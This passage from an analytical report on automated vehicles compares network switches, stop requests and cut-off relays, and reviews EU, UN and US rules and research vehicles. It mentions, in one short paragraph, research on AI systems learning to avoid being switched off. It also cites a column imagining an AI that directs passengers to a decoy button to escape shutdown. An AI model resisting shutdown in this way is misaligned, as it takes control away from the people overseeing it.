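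Hackaday made a more modest case for the switch, as protection between the discovery of a flaw and its repair. Most people keep driving recalled cars, so it would be useful to let them drive offline. There is some evidence that disconnection works. After the Jeep demonstration, Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners the repair on USB drives. A further change restricted access to the cars over the internet, which also protected Jeeps whose owners never installed the repair. That change needed no switch or action by the owners, so it supports disconnection more than a dashboard button.

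Unlike every other switch in this debate, the network switch doesn't require a quick reaction in either of these uses. Pressing it by accident also does little harm. Hackaday expected some owners to do so and then go to the dealership, angry that their music had stopped.

### Repairs and remote assistance

An offline car cannot receive software repairs over the air. If a driver disconnects the car permanently, as one Hackaday reader planned to do by gluing the switch in place with epoxy, it keeps its existing software flaws until someone updates it in a workshop.

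Consumer Watchdog replied that brakes should not run on unfinished software and that a mechanic should supervise any change to them. It cited a February 2018 update that left some Chrysler cars without a working rear-view camera. It also cited Tesla's Model 3, which the magazine *Consumer Reports* declined to recommend in May 2018, partly because of its inconsistent braking. About a week later Tesla sent an update to every Model 3, and the braking distance in a new test was nearly 20 feet (6 metres) shorter. The group concluded that Tesla had hardly had time to test the change on the road and that anyone able to improve brakes remotely might also be able to disable them.

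Both points are fair, but disconnected cars would have missed the repair. The car took too long to stop, and about a week later an update over the internet had improved its braking without a workshop visit, which many drivers would not have made. A switch that lets drivers reconnect the car keeps most of this benefit, since the car can download a repair while it is parked. However, the car is still exposed during the download, and the owner has to remember to do it.

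Fleets are in a better position because their vehicles return to a depot. The Transport Secretary's letter says that the roughly 600 electric buses in England made by the Chinese company Yutong get their updates from technicians in a workshop, not remotely. A robotaxi operator could update any software that affects driving the same way, though repairs would be slower.

Robotaxis' reliance on remote assistance is a more serious obstacle to such a switch. With the network off, nobody could have intervened remotely when Mike Johns's Waymo kept circling. Kröger and Brettin also list a lost radio connection as a reason for a minimal risk manoeuvre, so switching off the network may make some driverless cars stop. A frightened passenger might welcome that, but if news of an attack led thousands of passengers to press their switches in the same hour, the streets could fill with stopped taxis that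 nobody could help remotely.

The objection does not rule out a network switch in a driverless car, but the car must be able to finish the trip, or at least reach a safe place to stop, without outside help. A robotaxi that cannot do this is already unsafe in a tunnel or during a mobile-network failure, so the operator has reason to solve the problem whether or not the car has a switch.

### Remote shutdown as a target

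In 2025 the Norwegian company Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested whether outsiders could interfere with its electric buses. It took a new Yutong bus and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL into a chamber inside a mountain, where no outside signals could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air. Yutong also had access to the bus's control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could therefore, "in theory", stop the bus or make it unusable.

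Press reports went further than Ruter's findings. An Associated Press story, published by Broadband Breakfast as *Chinese-Made Buses Can be Halted Remotely* (2025), said the test had shown that the buses' manufacturer "could remotely turn them off". Ruter had found an access route but reported no shutdown. Thubron noted in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* that Ruter also had no evidence that Yutong had ever tried to shut down a bus.

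Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the bus's data unit had no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates affected only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. This does not fully address Ruter's finding, which was about the battery and power supply. An electric bus that loses power will stop even if nobody can control its brakes remotely. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that a later Danish review by the consultancy EY found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk than others, but EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus.

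The country of manufacture is a side issue. Sustainable Bus noted that Mercedes had also introduced over-the-air updates on a new bus, and the chief operating officer of Movia, a Danish transport company, said that any electric bus or car with online software could in principle be deactivated remotely. Some makers sell this ability as a feature. According to OKdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, General Motors says its OnStar service can stop a stolen car from restarting or slow it to idling speed, and lets fleet managers disable vehicles.

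A remote stop can be useful, especially to an operator whose driverless cars are malfunctioning, but it is also an attractive target. An attacker who takes it over doesn't need to learn how to control the brakes, because the maker has already built a command that stops the vehicle and a channel that sends it to the whole fleet. Even if every car stopped safely, stopping thousands at once could block a city's streets. This favours physical buttons in general, since a button with no network connection can stop only the car it is in.

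Ruter kept its buses connected and began to build firewalls and a system that delays incoming signals so that staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. The company could still isolate the Yutong bus easily, because the bus had only one route between the outside world and its critical functions. Danish officials also wanted to keep diagnostics and GPS online and rejected the removal of SIM cards, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Denmark Opens Probe Into Remote-Access Risks on Chinese Electric Buses*. An operator with technical staff can keep more functions online by filtering the connection than by switching it off. A private car owner has nobody to inspect the updates, so a switch remains the simpler protection.

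Neither measure helps against someone with physical access to the vehicle. In October 2026 the Chinese carmaker BYD criticized an Australian documentary about its Shark 6 pickup and said the "hacker" had tapped into the vehicle's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). If BYD is right, a network switch would have made no difference.

Ruter's experts compared today's buses to a car from 2016 and expected the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and automation. The next generation will connect more of its systems to one another, so it may lack the single connection that made the Yutong bus easy to isolate. Ruter wants to set its security requirements before those buses arrive.

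## The case for a stop carried out by the driving system

A network switch leaves the car moving, and a cut-off switch may leave it moving with nobody steering. With a stop request, a person asks for the stop and the driving system carries it out. The system can use everything it normally drives with, including its cameras, lidar, steering, brakes, indicators and horn.

A passenger may be the first to know that the car should stop, but the driving system has far better data on where it can stop. A passenger who smells burning hasn't been watching the traffic behind, and in a taxi with rear-facing seats may not see the road ahead. In an ordinary taxi, a passenger who feels sick asks the driver to pull over rather than reaching for the ignition key.

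### From the press to the stationary car

EU law covers a stop carried out by the driving system from beginning to end. The technical requirements are in Annex II of the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. The Commission's March 2026 amendment added an annex on automated parking but did not change Annex II.

Annex II requires the driving system to give occupants a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, so ordinary passengers can ask for a stop even though they have none of the on-board operator's other powers. If a passenger feels ill on a motorway at 100 km/h and touches the stop control, the request goes to the driving system, which keeps steering and keeps its distance from other cars while it prepares to stop.

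The system must then stop the car in the "safest possible place", given the surrounding traffic and road layout. On a motorway with a hard shoulder, that place may be a few hundred metres away. In a long tunnel it may be the far end, and a car travelling at 80 km/h takes 45 seconds to cover each kilometre. Annex II sets no time limit between the request and the standstill. A fixed limit would force some cars to stop in bad places, but without one, a passenger may find it hard to tell whether the system is still looking for a safe place or the control isn't working.

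The driving system must signal to the occupants that it intends to stop, and warn other road users as traffic rules require, for example with the hazard lights. A passenger who sees a message within a second of pressing the switch knows that the system has received the request, and drivers behind get a warning before the car slows down.

During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from 100 km/h, the car stops in about seven seconds and 96 metres. A full emergency stop on a dry road takes roughly half that distance, but it gives the driver behind much less time to react. The regulation allows harder braking if the driving system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

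For vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained occupants, such as some automated shuttles, the regulation sets a lower deceleration limit of 2.4 metres per second squared, unless specific traffic rules or an emergency require otherwise. From 50 km/h, a shuttle braking at that rate takes about 40 metres to stop, compared with 24 metres at the higher rate. A driving system can choose between these rates according to who is aboard and how urgent the stop is.

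In an emergency, automatically operated doors must unlock by themselves when it is safe. Passengers must also be able to leave a stationary vehicle by opening the doors or using an emergency exit. This second requirement is important in a fire because the system could incorrectly determine when it is safe to unlock the doors.

The car may leave its stopped state only after an operator, the system's self-checks or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Self-checks are reasonable after a sensor fault, since the system can test the sensor. They are much less convincing after a person has asked for the stop, because they cannot establish that a passenger feels better or that a rescuer is out from under the car. A good design would hold the car until a person releases it, but the regulation does not clearly require that.

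### What remote staff can do

Remote assistance can help with a stop, but a passenger's request to stop does not legally depend on it. EU law provides for a "remote intervention operator" only where the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. Where it does, the car must have an audiovisual link, marked with an unambiguous sign, that occupants can use to call the operator, and it must have cameras that show the cabin and the surroundings. The operator must also be able to open a powered door.

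An employee's powers to intervene help most when the passenger can't explain what is wrong. If the employee sees on the camera that a passenger has collapsed, they can request the stop, change the stopping point or unlock the door for an ambulance crew.

The remote operator is not allowed to drive the car. The driving system keeps steering and braking, and the operator can only make requests, choose stopping points or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is at a standstill. If the car has stopped somewhere awkward, the operator may ask it to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. A poor connection does less harm under this arrangement, because a half-second delay matters much less in choosing a lay-by than in steering.

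It also means that remote staff are no substitute for a working driving system. While Mike Johns's car was circling, a Waymo employee told him that staff could not control it, which many passengers would find alarming. But a channel that let staff steer would be far more useful to an attacker, for the same reasons that any remote shutdown is a target.

Annex II does not spell out that the passenger's control must work without a mobile connection, as Smiley wanted.

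### What the law requires

Annex II does not require a physical cut-off or even a button, because the "means to request" a stop could be an icon on a screen. It does require manufacturers to protect the driving system from unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation 155, and to show that their software updates comply with UN Regulation 156. These requirements are meant to keep attackers out, and Annex II does not add a separate way for passengers to stop the car if an attacker gets in.

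The European Commission's new annex on automated parking comes closer to the external stop button Lauren Weinstein called for. It applies to cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h and includes a test in which someone outside a moving car overrides or deactivates the system. In a second test, someone inside intervenes through the driving controls. The car then continues according to the strategy its manufacturer has declared, so using the controls doesn't necessarily switch off the automation. The annex doesn't specify what the outside control should be. A button on the bodywork might pass, but so might a command from the car park's control room, which a bystander couldn't use.

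The United Nations rules adopted on 24 June 2026 consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In driverless vehicles without a driver's seat, passengers must at least be able to request a stop, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*. A manufacturer can therefore meet this requirement without fitting a cut-off switch.

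The UN texts distinguish between automated systems that need a person ready to take over and those that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, a system that needs such a person must check that they are ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". AUTOCRYPT adds that the rules treat cyber security as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life, in line with UN Regulations 155 and 156. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a May 2026 amendment to the Global Technical Regulation set the deceleration for a fallback stop at 4 metres per second squared, the same figure as in the EU.

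Neither UN text binds carmakers everywhere yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting countries object. The Global Technical Regulation has to pass through national procedures first. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of the regulation, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

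By May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of its plans, the UN's working group had listed remote assistance among the topics that the first versions did not address, and deactivation of the driving system among those that needed improvement. The group's work on these topics is therefore an obvious place to propose a UN rule on cut-off switches.

Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts relied more on manufacturers' safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. This approach gives a manufacturer room to design a stop that suits its vehicle, but makes the quality of the stop harder for outsiders to check. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer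 organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". The warning also applies to stop requests, so an independent tester should check whether one works in a tunnel when the passenger is frightened and has a flat phone.

China has also written the manoeuvre into law. Its mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the driver of a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes so that it can stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes a roadside stop unsafe.

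### The driver's right to override

The rules are different when the car has a driver. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a level 3 system that drives on motorways while the driver remains available. The EU uses the regulation for automated cars that are not fully automated. The driver can override the system by turning the wheel or braking harder than the system does. A threshold prevents a light, accidental touch of the wheel from overriding it. The car must also have a dedicated control for switching the system off.

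As an exception to this right, the system may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This protects a driver who wakes suddenly and steers towards another car, but it also lets the software partly determine whether the driver gets control. Regulation 157 does not require a switch that cuts power to the computer.

A driver can override a system by braking while it stays ready to resume, whereas deactivation switches it off. In May 2026 the UK proposed replacing "override" with "deactivation" in the introduction to UN R157 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026).

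Lawmakers let drivers override the driving system but let passengers only request a stop, because a driver sits at a wheel and pedals and must remain able to take over. Giving a taxi passenger the same right to override would mean either fitting controls that a child could grab at speed or handing over a car that has no controls.

### Controls in current robotaxis

The leading American robotaxis divide the work the same way. Waymo's pull-over option does what the EU requires of a stop request. Its remote staff respond to queries from the car and make suggestions, while the onboard software keeps driving.

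Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so a police officer or firefighter can move one by hand once its automation is off. Zoox's taxi has no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can only request a stop from the car or the company, and a firefighter cannot move it by getting in and driving.

Tesla's Cybercab also has no wheel or pedals, but it has a manual control on its touchscreen, which emergency responders reach through Tesla support. This is a sensible way to move a car blocking a fire station's exit. It is a weak emergency control, because responders need a working screen, an available support line and an employee who understands the situation before they can move the car. As noted earlier, gloved hands and crash damage could also make the touchscreen hard to use.

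The EU allows something similar with more safeguards. For maintenance, or after a minimal risk manoeuvre, a person may drive a fully automated vehicle manually at up to 6 km/h, either from inside or by remote control from up to 10 metres away with the vehicle in direct view. Unless it has failed, the driving system must still detect obstacles and help stop the vehicle before it hits one. A hand-held control of this kind would suit a fire crew better than a touchscreen and a telephone call, but the crew would need to have one with them.

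### Emergency responders

Rules for responders have to cover stopping the car, keeping it still and, when it blocks an ambulance, moving it.

California's rules allow emergency responders to override a driverless car's automation. Under Assembly Bill 1777, whose main requirements took effect in July 2026, companies must also maintain a dedicated telephone line for responders and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. Responders can send a company an electronic message marking out an emergency area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Such a message can keep a whole fleet away from a fire, which a button on a single car can't do. But it relies on the network, and two minutes is too long when a firefighter sees a taxi rolling towards a hose.

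An override that hands control back to a person is also much easier to justify for a responder than for a passenger, because the responder is awake, has some training and is usually standing beside a stationary car. Controlling access to the override is the harder problem. If anyone can use it, a thief can too, but requiring a code or a call to the company delays the responder.

Texas has concentrated on planning. Since May 2026, companies have needed state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. They must give the authorities a plan explaining how responders can contact the company's support staff, tell whether the automation is on, and safely remove the vehicle from the road. The vehicle must also be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails. A plan helps only the crews who have read it, and crews that deal with several companies' cars must remember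 several procedures. A common external control would be simpler, but the plans Texas requires don't depend on one.

Draft guidance for the UN rules also leaves the method open. Under a British proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a driving system should be able to detect and respond to instructions from road-safety agents, such as "pull over", "give way" or "move out of the way". The instructions may come through lights, sirens, signs or spoken messages. A manufacturer may also rely on remote staff or let the agent drive. The guidance explains the rules without adding new obligations, so it would not give a police officer a right to any particular control.

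### Asking the system under suspicion

The main objection to a stop request is that it goes to the computer the passenger may have reason to distrust. A faulty computer may fail to act on the request, and an attacker who controlled the computer could make the screen display a message that the car was stopping while it drove on.

Even if the computer carries out the request, it may stop in a bad place. A taxi that has driven into shallow floodwater because it did not recognise the water could park where the water is deepest. This is another reason to offer passengers a "stop here" option, at least at low speed.

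EU law requires the driving system to diagnose its own faults and, when it can no longer drive, to start a minimal risk manoeuvre without waiting for a request. If the brakes or steering have deteriorated, the system must adapt the manoeuvre to what still works. The objection to relying on the driving system is therefore strongest when the system misdiagnoses its condition, or when an attacker has made it report that it is working normally.

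Defenders of the stop request can argue that most people who want to stop a driverless car have reasons other than a computer that is out of control. They feel ill, they have left a bag behind, someone is threatening them, or a cat is under the car. In these situations the computer can still drive, and switching it off would remove the safest means of stopping. Suppose 1,000 passengers press a button on fast roads and the computer is out of control in one of their cars. A cut-off switch might help that passenger, but it would leave the other 999 in moving cars without the system that was steering them.

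The number in that example is invented, and a real one would make the reply stronger. The circling and flooding incidents support the same conclusion, but news stories are a poor sample, since the press rarely reports on a passenger who stops a taxi because of nausea.

Better records could show how often passengers ask for a stop and how often they don't get one. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to make companies state in incident reports whether the car had started a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether remote staff had been involved. In the EU, the driving system must record the start of each such manoeuvre and, as appropriate, the reason for it. But the European Commission's list of events to record does not include the passenger's request, so if a passenger pressed the control and the car did nothing, the required record might contain no trace of the press. Recording every press, preferably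 on a device that the driving computer can't alter, would capture these failures.

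## Whether a switch still works when the driving system is compromised

If an attacker controls the driving computer, its software may ignore a request to stop, and a switch that shuts the computer off leaves nobody driving. *Red Kill Switch for AI Autonomous Systems May Not be a Life Saver* (Eliot, 2021), a column in the trade publication AI Trends, gives the example of a passenger on a freeway at 65 mph (105 km/h) who suspects that the AI is in trouble and hits a red button. If the AI disengages at once, the passengers have no controls to take over, and Eliot calls the car "an unguided missile". If the AI stays on long enough to find a safe place to stop, the passenger has to spend several seconds or even several minutes relying on a system they no longer trust.

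Eliot accepts that a stop request makes sense in a medical emergency, when the computer is working. He is more doubtful when the computer has a virus. The virus might make the car drive dangerously, or only use up so much of the computer's capacity that the driving suffers. An overloaded computer may still carry out a stop request, although late, but one that an attacker fully controls will do so only if it suits the attacker.

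He also considers a separate component whose only job is to stop the car, but objects that an attacker could corrupt that too. The corrupted component might even do more harm than the main system once the button activated it. Pressing the button also might not keep the automation off, because one of the car's many subsystems could detect that the main computer had stopped and restart it within a fraction of a second, too fast for the passenger to notice.

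Many computers have a watchdog, a timer that restarts them when they stop responding. This helps after a crash, but it would also restart a compromised computer with the malicious software still stored in it. Factory emergency stops avoid this problem by staying engaged until a person resets them. In a car, the button could lock in the pressed position and keep a circuit open, so no subsystem could restore power. A technician would have to reset it, since a passenger can't tell whether the software is clean. Eliot, writing about a network switch, imagines a passenger who alternates between a red button and a green one without getting the car to drive properly.

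An attacked driving system is a different problem from an AI system that has learned to avoid being switched off. DeepMind and Oxford University were trying to prevent AI systems from learning this, according to the World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still treated that problem as unsolved.

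Eliot's dilemma applies most strongly to a car in which one computer does everything. Most cars have dozens of control units, and the designer can run the wire from the button to any of several places. That choice determines how much of the car an attacker must control to stop the button from working.

### What attackers have taken from drivers

In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego (UCSD) remotely stopped the engine and disabled the brakes of a moving Chevrolet Impala. According to UCSD, the team took its findings directly to carmakers. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, said that someone might lose data or a password through a flaw in an ordinary computer, but that this has nothing like the "visceral effect" of brakes that suddenly fail.

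Valasek and Miller (2015) took control of some physical functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over a network, without altering the car beforehand. Their paper, *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered critics who had objected that an attacker would first need close physical access to the car. Fortune (2015) reported that the two researchers could reach the dashboard functions, steering, brakes and transmission from a laptop that might be across the country.

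Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *Wired*, had agreed to drive the Jeep in their demonstration. According to ITS International's summary of his account, the researchers began with the air conditioning, the entertainment system and the windscreen wipers. Then they cut the transmission, and the Jeep slowly came to a halt. Later they disabled the brakes, and Greenberg pumped the pedal without effect while the car slid into a ditch. At that stage they could take over the steering only when the Jeep was in reverse.

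Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) reports that, a year after their first demonstration, the hackers could also apply the parking brake, interfere with the cruise control and use the automatic parking system to jerk the steering wheel through 180 degrees while the car was moving. They used the same model of Jeep, but without the software fix that the carmaker had issued after the first demonstration. According to Engadget, the attack would be extremely difficult in a real-world setting.

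Neither the Impala nor the Jeep had an automated driving system. The researchers interfered with the engine, transmission and brakes through electronics found in ordinary cars, so a button that cut power to a driving computer would not have helped Greenberg. In an automated car, an attacker who gets from the entertainment system to the in-car network might likewise be able to disable the brakes without tampering with the driving computer. A passenger who then shut that computer off would disable the only part of the car still issuing correct driving commands.

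The Jeep attack also shows a weakness of hand-back switches. Greenberg was awake, able to drive, and had a brake pedal, but he lost control because the attackers had disabled the brakes. A hand-back switch therefore protects against a compromised car only if the driver has at least one way to brake that the car's electronics can't disable.

In 2016 the researchers needed the Jeep's parking system because it could turn the wheel electronically. Automated cars steer electronically at every speed, so an attacker who reached the right part of the network would not need to misuse a parking function.

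These demonstrations are about a decade old. The 2016 work used an unrepaired car, which suggests that Chrysler's repair worked, and manufacturers have since had to meet UN Regulation 155. Neither Ruter's bus test nor the BYD case shows that anyone can disable a current car's brakes from far away. But the regulation doesn't settle what a passenger's button should do if an attacker gains access to the vehicle despite it.

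### Four ways to wire the button

Motional describes its red button as "a switch or other control", which would fit any of the four arrangements below. The arrangements differ in what an attacker must already control to stop the button from working, and in what the car does if the button works.

| Where the button leads | What an attacker must control for a press to fail | What happens if the press works |
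|---|---|---|
| The driving computer | The driving computer | The computer chooses a place to stop and stops there |
| Another controller on the in-car network | That controller, or the messages between it and the brakes | The controller commands the brakes, usually without choosing a place |
| A relay that cuts drive power or command lines | The relay itself, by physical access, or a source of power or commands that the relay does not cut | The motor stops driving the wheels; braking and steering depend on what works without the automation |
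| A relay that starts an independent safe-stop controller | The safe-stop controller, or a part that it shares with the rest of the car | The safe-stop controller brings the car to a simple stop |

**If the driving computer reads the button,** an attacker who controls that computer can stop the button from working. Koopman, Kane and Black listed this arrangement as a mistake. Eliot points out that a spoken request has the same weakness, because the system has to be working to understand it. He also imagines a system that directs people to a decoy button. He presents this mainly as a trick by a future AI that tries to avoid being shut off, but adds that ordinary software could be programmed to do the same.

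**Another controller reads the button.** If the button is wired directly to the brake controller, a compromised driving computer can't defeat it merely by ignoring it. However, the computer normally sends commands to the brake controller over the in-car network. If it keeps sending commands to release the brakes, the result depends on which input the controller obeys. A careful designer would give the button priority over every network message. If a different unit reads the button and has to pass the press on as a network message, the attacker may also be able to stop that message from taking effect.

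Some vehicles have a controller that shuts off the motor when the main computer stops sending commands. Camara, Waltham and colleagues (2023), in *OpenPodcar*, describe such a "heartbeat" mechanism in a mobility scooter that they converted into a self-driving research vehicle. A small controller shuts down the motors unless it receives a correctly formatted and time-stamped command within 0.1 seconds. This protects well against a crashed computer, but not against a compromised one that sends correctly formatted commands to drive into a wall.

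A relay is a switch that an electric current holds open or closed, and it cuts either the power or the driving system's commands. If pressing the button interrupts that current, the relay's contacts open, and no software can close them. An attacker would have to reach the car and bridge the contacts, or find a part of the car that can still move it after the relay opens.

Whether a switch still works depends largely on where its relay sits. A relay in the driving computer's power supply doesn't stop an attacker who has entered through another unit, as in the Jeep. A relay between the motor and its power supply stops the motor no matter which unit the attacker controls. A relay in a command line can be worse than none, because losing the signal doesn't always stop the vehicle. In the scooter that Camara and colleagues converted, a single voltage set both speed and direction. About 1.9 volts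 meant stop, about 3 volts meant very fast forward, and zero volts meant very fast reverse. If a wire had come loose or a relay had opened in that line, the scooter could have reversed at high speed. Their emergency cut-off therefore interrupts the power supply through the ignition circuit without changing the speed signal.

**A relay starts an independent safe-stop controller.** Pressing the switch transfers control of the brakes from the driving computer to a small separate unit with its own battery and its own connection to the brakes. An attacker who controls only the driving computer can't prevent the stop. This arrangement comes closest to resolving Eliot's dilemma, because the car doesn't rely on the suspect computer or keep rolling without anyone in control. It is also the most expensive arrangement and the hardest to build well, since every part the stop depends on must be independent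 of the driving computer.

### Cut-offs in three research vehicles

The successor to that scooter shows how well a relay can work under favourable conditions. Soni, Waltham and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the scooter with new electronics and software, as described in *OpenPodcar2*. The new vehicle can carry a person at up to 15 km/h and cost about $7,000 to build from new parts. The team at the University of Lincoln designed its safety systems to meet a British university's rules for autonomous driving among the public on campus.

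Throughout every drive, an experimenter holds a dead man's handle, a switch that a person must keep pressed. Letting go opens a relay between the drive motor and the electronics that power it. Current holds off the motor's electromagnetic brake, so the brake engages when the current stops. The handle's wires run to the vehicle's main control board, but Soni and colleagues say that the cut-off works independently of both the board's firmware and the self-driving software.

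The vehicle also has an electronic emergency stop, a message to the control board over the vehicle's own network. The self-driving software's link to the board sends it when the network connection fails. This stop can shut the vehicle down more gently than the handle, but only while the low-level systems are working. An attacker who controlled the laptop that drives the vehicle could keep the connection up and never send the message, but couldn't keep the motor running after the experimenter let go of the handle. The team's parts list prices the three parts of the handle's cutoff at $10 for the hand switch, $13 for a small relay and $40 for the power relay, together less than 1% of the cost of the vehicle.

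The handle also makes most of its faults easy to notice. The power relay stays closed only while current flows through its coil, so a broken wire stops the vehicle and the experimenter finds out at once. With a red button that completes a circuit when pressed, a broken wire could go unnoticed for months, until a passenger needed the button.

This cut-off leaves the steering motor running because it has a separate supply, so after the experimenter lets go, a compromised computer could still steer the vehicle until it stops. According to the build instructions, the handle and the electronic emergency stop also act through the same power relay. If the relay's contacts welded together, as sometimes happens under high current, neither would stop the drive motor.

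AutoRally, a model racing truck from Georgia Tech, has a cut-off that interrupts a command but leaves the power on. The truck is a metre long, weighs about 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018), in *AutoRally*, describe three layers of protection:

- A relay disconnects the throttle signal when the operator operates a button on a handheld transmitter, when the transmitter's signal fails, or when the truck loses power.
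- A second control on the transmitter switches the truck from computer control to manual control.
- A stop message, which any program in the system can send, tells the truck's software to stop driving autonomously.

The first two layers have their own radio link and bypass the main computer, so they would still work if that computer were compromised. The stop message is convenient on a test track because one button can send it to every truck within radio range. But it relies on a program on the same computer that drives the truck, so a compromised truck might not stop.

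Goldfain and colleagues state that AutoRally has no true emergency stop that disconnects power from its actuators, because one would not fit its size, cost and power limits. They say that in practice the three layers let an operator disable the truck and take over without delay. This arrangement is reasonable for a 22 kg model on a closed track. But the motor controller still has battery power after the throttle relay opens, so a fault in it could leave the operator with no way to cut the power.

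*Autonomous Electric Race Car Design* (Funk, Alatur and colleagues, 2017) describes eRod, a race car that bachelor's students at ETH Zurich made autonomous. The students added batteries that can run the automation for about 15 minutes if the car's 12-volt system fails completely. This is sensible because the car drives on mountain roads, where a power failure on a bend shouldn't also disable the steering. However, a switch in the ordinary 12-volt supply would not stop the automation.

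The students therefore put an emergency button beside the driver's seat to cut the power to all the actuators. It works even if the car has extra batteries, because it cuts the power between the batteries and the actuators. The automated brake is an electric motor that pulls the brake pedal with metal cables, so the button also disables automatic braking. That is acceptable only because someone always sits in the driver's seat and can press the pedal by foot whatever the automation does.

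The students found that the driver's best way to stop the automation was to turn the steering wheel. If the torque exceeds 7.5 newton metres, a controller registers human intervention and starts an emergency stop. This is the second wiring in the table, with the steering wheel as the button. Turning the wheel is faster and more natural than finding a switch, but it depends on a controller that the automation also uses, so the team needed the emergency button as well. They reported 1,000 km of testing without an accident, too short a distance to show how the system handles rare failures, and they did not test it against an attacker.

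When the eRod's computer triggers an emergency stop because of an obstacle, it keeps steering while the car brakes. The students reasoned that this was usually safer than going straight or steering at random. The computer can't keep steering when someone presses the emergency button, because the button also cuts off the steering motor.

### Why a road car is harder

A person walking beside OpenPodcar2 can hold its handle for an entire drive. No taxi passenger would do that on a half-hour trip, so a road car needs a button that someone presses. Unlike a fault in the handle, a fault in the button can go unnoticed unless the car checks the button's circuit in some other way.

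A car at motorway speed is also harder to stop safely. At 100 km/h, each kilogram of a car carries about 44 times as much kinetic energy as it would at OpenPodcar2's top speed, so the car needs much more distance to stop. A brake that clamps fully when the current stops works well on a mobility scooter, but on a car at motorway speed it might lock the wheels in a bend. Most cars' main brakes need pressure from the driver's foot or a pump, so they don't engage if a cut-off switch removes the power and nobody presses the pedal.

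Many trains and heavy lorries have air brakes that come on when something fails and the pressure drops. But they usually also have a driver who can steer or slow down in good time. A cut-off switch that applied such a brake in a driverless car would keep the car from rolling on, but it would not steer the car as it slowed.

Redundancy also makes a cut-off switch harder to design. A level 4 car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself after many kinds of fault, so its designers give it spare computers, spare batteries and more than one way to brake. A cut-off switch has to disconnect all of these, as the eRod's batteries illustrate. Missing one may leave an attacker in control, but disconnecting them all removes the equipment that would have stopped the car safely after an ordinary fault, which is far more common than an attack.

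### What an independent safe-stop controller would need

The solution to this conflict is to leave one piece of equipment running that the attacker can't reach. Pressing the switch would open a relay that blocks the driving computer's commands to the brakes. It would also start the safe-stop controller, which would turn on the hazard lights, slow the car to a stop at a moderate rate and hold it there until a technician reset the system. The controller would need a separate battery, a separate measurement of the car's speed and a separate way to apply the brakes.

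The relay itself has to block the driving computer's commands to the brakes. If the driving computer and the safe-stop controller could both command the brakes, a compromised computer could send a release command while the controller was applying them.

Steering is the hard part of an emergency stop. A controller that only brakes is simple, but it lets the car leave its lane on a bend. In the design by Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, the driving computer presets a stopping manoeuvre, which works if the power suddenly fails. However, a compromised computer could preset a manoeuvre that steers into oncoming traffic. In the last mode of the safety concept with a main channel and a safety channel, a controller sends its braking commands over the car's network, so an attacker who has taken over that network could interfere with them. Both designs were responses to breakdowns, and neither could serve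 unchanged as a defence against an attack.

The safe-stop controller could also have its own camera to follow the lane markings. It would then need software to interpret the images, and that software might misread roadworks or a wet road at night. Each added ability improves the stop in normal traffic but makes the controller harder to check. With enough of them, the controller becomes a second driving computer that also needs protection.

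As a compromise, the controller could hold the steering angle the wheels had shortly before the switch was pressed and correct it with a simple sensor that measures how fast the car is turning. This would keep the car on a roughly constant curve, which suits a long bend but not a place where the road straightens. The car could not avoid obstacles, but the method needs no map, camera or network connection. If an attacker controls the driving computer, a blind stop along the current curve is probably the passenger's best option.

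### Two units that fail together

The case for a second unit usually rests on multiplying the two units' failure rates. Suppose the driving computer and the safe-stop controller each fail to carry out one stop in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail on the same stop once in a million. A fleet whose passengers request 10,000 stops a year would then average one double failure per century.

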